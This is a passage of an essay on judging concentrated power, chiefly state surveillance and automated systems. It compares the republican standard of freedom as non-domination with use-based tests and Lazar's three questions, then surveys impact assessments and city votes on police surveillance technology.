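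The worry about concentrated power is harder to answer, and it applies most clearly to chip tracking. Barnett wants new chips to work only if they prove their location, because inspectors can't rely on a tracking device that owners can switch off. Whoever decides which locations are valid could then shut down computers anywhere in the world. A chip that only reported its location would give that authority less power but would be easier to evade. If governments choose the stronger design, they could require several independent bodies to agree before anyone disables a chip, and let owners appeal to a court. International inspectors would provide a further check, since rival states have strong reason to expose cheating, but they would have less reason to object if a government used the system against its own citizens.

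## Judging power by what it could do and by how it is used

An authority that could switch off AI chips anywhere in the world might never misuse that power. People who judge power by how it is used would then have little to object to, but those who judge it by what it could do would object as soon as the authority had it. People disagreed in much the same way about the NSA's phone records, with officials stressing how few phone numbers analysts used to start their searches and critics stressing how many records the agency held.

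### Power that nobody has used

The philosopher Philip Pettit has done the most to develop a standard for judging power by what its holder could do. He outlined it as "anti-power" in 1996 and a year later named it freedom as non-domination. It revives the idea, from ancient Rome and later republican writers, that people are free only if nobody can interfere in their choices at will. On this view, anyone who has that ability dominates them, even without ever using it.

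The usual example is a slave with a kind master. Republicans consider this slave unfree because the slave still depends on the master's goodwill, and only a change in the laws and customs behind the master's power would end that dependence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* explains that if freedom meant only being left alone, the slave would be fairly free and would become freer by learning to please the master, which republicans find absurd.

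The historian Quentin Skinner applied this idea to surveillance after the Snowden leak. In an interview with Richard Marshall, he rejected the British government's assurance that innocent people had nothing to fear. He argued that a person loses liberty when someone has the power to read their emails, whether or not anyone reads them. Schneier (2016), in *Helen Nissenbaum on Regulating Data Collection and Use*, reports a similar argument from Nissenbaum, a privacy scholar, against regulating only the use of data. If the collector gains power over people by holding their data, rules on use come too late to stop the collector from gaining it. *Digital Domination* (2025) extends the argument to technology executives who can influence elections in countries that can't hold them to account.

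This standard seems to condemn far too much. Any state that can arrest murderers could also arrest its critics, and any hospital could misuse its files. The philosopher Thomas Simpson argued in 2017 that freedom from domination is impossible. Republican theorists want the people to control the state, so people must be able to join together and resist it. But people who could join together against a government could also join together against any one person, as the customers in a café could if they decided to throw someone out.

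Lovett and Pettit (2019) reply in *Preserving Republican Freedom* that people who might form a group do not yet have the group's power. Suppose a woman runs through a park every evening, and two neighbours would like to attack her but could succeed only together. Until each knows what the other wants and they have a plan, they can't attack her and so do not dominate her. White customers in a café in the segregated American South met both conditions. They all knew that the others would help to eject a Black customer, so they dominated that customer even if they did nothing.

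The distinction helps in judging databases. While Social Security and immigration files were separate, officials had only the potential to use them to check the citizenship of whole voter rolls. Linking the files gave them the ability. But officials built the linked system in less than two months, and Lovett and Pettit accept that people may reasonably fear a group that could easily organise itself. Judging capacity therefore means asking how quickly officials could turn separate files into a working system, as well as what they can do today.

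The political philosopher Seth Lazar (2024, *Lecture I*) rejects the republican standard because he thinks removing every possibility of interference is neither achievable nor desirable. He prefers to reduce the risk of wrongful interference. For long-lasting data, the two views are closer than they seem. Suppose, for illustration, that a population register has a 1% chance each year of passing to a government that would use it to persecute people. The chance of this happening within 50 years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. Someone who cares only about risk would have good reason to worry about what the register contains, however much they trust the present government.

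### Judging the use

The other standard is to judge power by the holder's purpose, whether the holder needs the power for that purpose, whether the harm is in proportion to the benefit, and how the power affects the people subject to it. Suppose a police force wants cameras that read number plates. Finding stolen cars is a good purpose, but ordinary patrols might do it nearly as well. The force could delete innocent drivers' records the same day or keep them for five years. Its officers might also stop people mostly in poor districts because the force put the cameras there.

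These tests allow finer distinctions than the capacity standard does. The philosopher Tom Sorell, in *Bulk Collection, Intrusion and Domination*, judges how intrusive surveillance is by how far it reaches into the private zones of body, home and mind. A microphone hidden in a bedroom can expose all three, and it also records people whom nobody suspects. Sorell considers bulk phone records much less intrusive, and rejects comparisons between the NSA and the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. This may underrate phone records, since a pattern of calls can reveal an illness, but Sorell is right that they are less intrusive than a recording of someone's bedroom.

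The main weakness of this standard is that overseers usually find abuse only after it has happened, and they depend on information that the holder controls. The FISA court learned that the NSA was breaking its search rules only when the government reported it. In 2020, a Dutch court reviewed SyRI, a system that combined government records to flag people who might be committing welfare fraud, but the government would not disclose how the system calculated risk. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but it could not check whether the intrusion was proportionate, and ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life. Courts can reduce the information problem by counting secrecy against the holder, as this one did, but only if somebody knows that the system exists and sues.

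Harms that are tiny for each person are also easy to miss. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, notes that modest effects on individuals can add up to a great deal of power when few people control the system. If two candidates in an election had five million supporters each, a social media company that persuaded one in 500 of one candidate's supporters to switch would move 10,000 votes and create a margin of 20,000, yet hardly any voter would notice anything worth complaining about.

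The two standards differ most on secret surveillance that nobody has acted on. When people know someone may be watching, they censor themselves, and Skinner points out that both sides can count this as a loss of liberty. If they don't know, their behaviour doesn't change, so little is wrong by a use standard, but a republican still considers them unfree. The republican view is more useful here because it gives a reason to object before anyone misuses the records.

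### Power that has to answer to people

Republicans object to power only when the people subject to it do not control it, so they can accept a capable state. In Pettit's example, Andrea gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only with a day's notice, even if she begs for it sooner. When Bob refuses her the key, he interferes with her choices but does not dominate her, because he is following her instructions. A state can likewise hold great power without dominating its citizens if they control how it uses that power.

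Republican theorists disagree about what counts as control. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some require effective rules that everyone concerned knows, while others require the people affected to control whoever holds the power, directly or indirectly. Pettit's version of democracy relies on citizens being able to contest decisions. Officials must give public reasons, everyone must have an equal chance to object, and an impartial body must hear the objections. Skinner wants people to know in advance which activities the state watches and why, and wants surveillance agencies to answer to Parliament as well as ministers.

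*A Neo-Republican Theory of Just State Surveillance* (2020) argues that accountable surveillance can protect freedom, because the state may need it to stop some people from dominating others. For example, if the police can't investigate a protection racket, the gang can keep extorting shopkeepers. Sorell also criticizes bulk collection mainly for its lack of accountability. Sorell calls it domination "on a modest scale" because so much of it was secret that even legislators with security clearance could not examine it properly. On that view, it would have been acceptable for the NSA to keep similar records under much better supervision.

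The Dutch population register is a hard case for this reply. Before 1940 an elected government ran it under public law, so by the republican test it probably dominated nobody. Lovett and Pettit require protection that holds even if the power holder's wishes change, but Dutch law could not protect anyone from an invader who took control of the register. Republicans could ask for safeguards that would survive an invasion, but few would, apart from not having the data. Accountability is therefore a good reason to let a state hold power, but a weaker reason to let it hold records that would be disastrous if someone else seized them.

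### Lazar's three questions

*Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) offers a test that combines parts of both standards. It applies to automated systems that help determine what people may know, what they may have and what options they get. Lazar asks what the power is for, how it is used, and who holds it.

The "what" question is whether power serves good ends, such as fair outcomes and people's well-being. The "how" question is whether power is used properly. Its holder must treat like cases alike, explain decisions to the people affected, let them challenge the results, and face review and possible removal for persistent misconduct. The "who" question is whether the holder has the authority to decide. Lazar thinks institutions that shape much of people's lives must get this authority from those people, through democratic procedures.

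Good ends are not enough to justify power, because someone who rules others well but can't be challenged still leaves them at risk and treats them as less than equals. Lazar allows that a grave emergency may sometimes override these objections, but thinks such cases should be rare. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Apple and Google designed the system that contact-tracing apps needed to work well on their phones, and chose a design that protected privacy but could not support the work of human contact tracers. Lazar argues that even if this was the right balance, public health authorities should have chosen it. The Oversight Board that Facebook created to review its decisions on users' posts faces the same objection. Its rulings are often reasonable and its procedures careful, but it has authority only because Facebook gave it some.

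The table applies the three questions to the wartime records and the phone-records programme.

| Power | What was it for? | How did the holder exercise it? | Who held it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch register before 1940 | Ordinary administration | Under public law | Officials of an elected government |
| Dutch register under occupation | Persecution and murder | By published orders that nobody could safely contest | An occupier with no authority from the Dutch |
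| US census figures, 1941–1942 | Removing people because of their ancestry | With tables that did not clearly break the law | An elected government, but many of those affected could not vote |
| Phone records, 2006–2013 | Counterterrorism, with little result | Under court rules, but with a secret reading of the law | Elected leaders and judges, without the public's knowledge |
| Phone records, 2015–2019 | Counterterrorism, with little result | Under narrower orders, but with recurring errors | An elected government, after a public debate in Congress |

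The occupied Netherlands fails on all three questions, but the other cases give mixed answers. The American census figures do worst on the "what" question, even though an elected government used them and Congress later voted to loosen the confidentiality law. The "who" answer is also weaker than it first appears. If authority has to come from the people subject to the power, a majority that excludes them can't supply it. Immigrants from Japan could not become citizens until 1952, and many of their American-born children were too young to vote.

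Counterterrorism was a good aim for both phone-records programmes, so the early programme's worst failures were in how the government ran it and in the public's ignorance of it. The 2015 reform improved both, but the second programme still produced almost nothing useful. A government can therefore have proper authority for a programme that isn't worth having.

The Dutch register shows a limit of Lazar's test, which covers the power someone holds now. In 1938 an official could have given a decent answer to each of the three questions, but by 1941 every answer had changed, although the cards were largely the same. To judge a register that will last for decades, people also need the capacity standard, which covers what a later holder could do with it.

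### How people stop asking

Either standard is useful only if somebody applies it. In *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), Langdon Winner called the usual failure to do so "technological somnambulism", or sleepwalking. He observed that people tend to think of technologies as tools that they pick up, use and put down. They judge a new tool by whether it works and pay little attention to how it changes the conditions they live under. The Knight Institute essay *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* similarly predicts that once AI systems are commonplace, people will see them as mere conveniences and no longer as technologies that raise ethical questions.

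In *The End of the Modern World* (1950), the Catholic philosopher Romano Guardini thought that modern people treat every increase in power as progress, and that their power has grown faster than their ability to use it well. His view is more pessimistic than Winner's, because even people who wake from Winner's sleepwalking and ask the right questions may still lack the judgement and self-restraint to act on the answer.

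Pope Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* is an encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching, "on safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". According to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*. In that earlier letter, Leo XIII defended industrial workers against employers with far more bargaining power. The new letter's stated subject is the person, which puts AI's effects on people ahead of what the technology can do.

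Presenting a new power as a way to save money is one common habit that keeps people from asking what it will do to them. In 2016 San Diego's council approved thousands of energy-saving streetlights with sensors to count traffic. The sensors included cameras, police began using the footage in 2018, and many residents learned of this only in 2019. The Dutch register's designers had promised simpler administration, and President Trump promised that his 2025 order on data sharing would reduce waste and fraud. These aims were reasonable, but people who consider only efficiency will compare the new system with a slower one and will not ask who gains power from it.

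People can't object to a secret programme if they don't know it exists. The few who do know about it hear mostly from the people who run it, as the judges of the FISA court did.

Routine renewal is harder to notice. Each time the FISA court's phone-records orders came up for renewal, the judge could see that colleagues had already accepted the programme, so it was natural to check only whether anything had changed since the last order.

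A large power can also come from many small decisions that nobody adds up. The Knight Institute essay counted 157 AI tools in 64 civilian bodies of the American government, and the government's own inventory for 2024 listed more than 1,700 uses. Each tool may contain a choice that looks technical. For example, a tool that predicts who will be a good teacher can reject more good candidates so that fewer bad ones are hired, and a programmer may set that balance without any official discussing it. Lazar's example is Northpointe, whose software predicts whether defendants will reoffend. When the company's managers chose one definition of fairness over another, they affected bail decisions in many places at once, which no single judge could do.

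*Beyond Individual Accountability* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2024) adds that experts settle many such questions among themselves, in standards bodies and professional groups. They may do this well, but they tend to debate how to make a system fair or accurate. Whether a child protection office, for example, should use the system at all is a political question, and often none of the experts is responsible for raising it.

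### Impact assessments

An impact assessment makes an organisation write down what a planned system will do, whom it could harm and how to reduce the harm. Since 2002, American federal agencies have had to complete a privacy impact assessment before developing or buying many systems that handle personal information. The EU AI Act will require public bodies to assess the effects on people's rights before using many high-risk systems, though the 2026 delay postponed this duty too.

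The quality of the assessments depends heavily on who writes them. *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (2008), by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, compares how two American departments assessed plans to put radio chips in travel documents. The State Department's assessment was cursory, while the Department of Homeland Security's was much more thorough. Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the difference largely to Homeland Security's privacy office, which had its own experts and enough standing to influence the decision. Two cases can't establish a general rule, but the result is plausible, because an official who only has to fill in a form has little reason to find a problem.

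Outsiders may also be unable to force an assessment. The Electronic Privacy Information Center sued because the government had not completed the required assessments before deciding to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. In 2019 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the group could not bring the case because it had not shown that it or its members had suffered the kind of harm needed to sue. The government could therefore skip the assessments without a court deciding whether it had broken the law.

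Canada has tried to give assessments practical consequences. Since 2019 its federal rules have required a questionnaire for automated systems that make or help make decisions about people. The score puts a system on one of four levels, and a human must make the final decision on the upper two. Researchers led by Joanna Redden listed about 300 automated tools in the federal government in a 2024 register, but the government had published only around twenty assessments by then. Many of the tools were probably outside the rules, since some only sort documents or translate text. The public still can't easily tell whether officials exempted a tool or forgot to assess it.

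Public registers help with this more basic problem. Bogiatzis-Gibbons cites registers of government AI systems in Chile, Connecticut, Helsinki and Amsterdam, and wants each entry to state a system's purpose, its data and what it can do. Few citizens will read these entries, so the registers depend on journalists and campaign groups to find the important ones. Bogiatzis-Gibbons would also add a supervisory branch of government that is independent of the executive. Agencies would then not be left to judge their own plans. The branch would need technical staff and the power to demand documents, or it would depend on the agencies for its information.

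### Votes on police surveillance

More than twenty American cities and counties go further and require elected officials to vote on police surveillance technology. Santa Clara County in California passed the first of these ordinances in 2016. Typically the police must explain what a tool does, what it costs and how long they will keep the data, and propose rules for its use. The public can then comment, and the council votes before the police may buy the tool. Afterwards the police report every year on how they used it. This procedure covers all three of Lazar's questions, and voters can remove the officials who make the decision.

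Such a vote can change the result, especially when it is held early. In 2014, before the ordinances spread, public opposition led Oakland's council to restrict a planned citywide surveillance centre to the port. The council later created a permanent privacy commission and passed its own ordinance.

Officials can still miss what they are supposed to review. Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft studied Seattle's ordinance in *Municipal surveillance regulation and algorithmic accountability* (2019) and found that, in notable cases, city employees did not recognise that a surveillance tool relied on algorithms or machine learning. A council that reads the employees' description could approve a camera without knowing that its software also analyses the footage.

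A vote does not guarantee restraint either. San Diego passed an ordinance in 2022 after the dispute over its streetlights. A year later the police asked for a new set of streetlight cameras with number-plate readers. The council approved them against the advice of the city's privacy board, and in 2024 it narrowed the ordinance. The council knew it was voting on police cameras, something few residents had understood in 2016, and voters could hold its members responsible, even if people who wanted fewer cameras will see the outcome as a failure.

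San Francisco's voters loosened the city's surveillance rules in March 2024, letting the police use many new tools for up to a year before submitting a policy to elected officials for approval. The voters' decision had clear democratic authority, and a trial can show whether a tool works. But by the end of the year, officers will have trained on the tool and built cases with it, so the officials will find it much harder to refuse approval.
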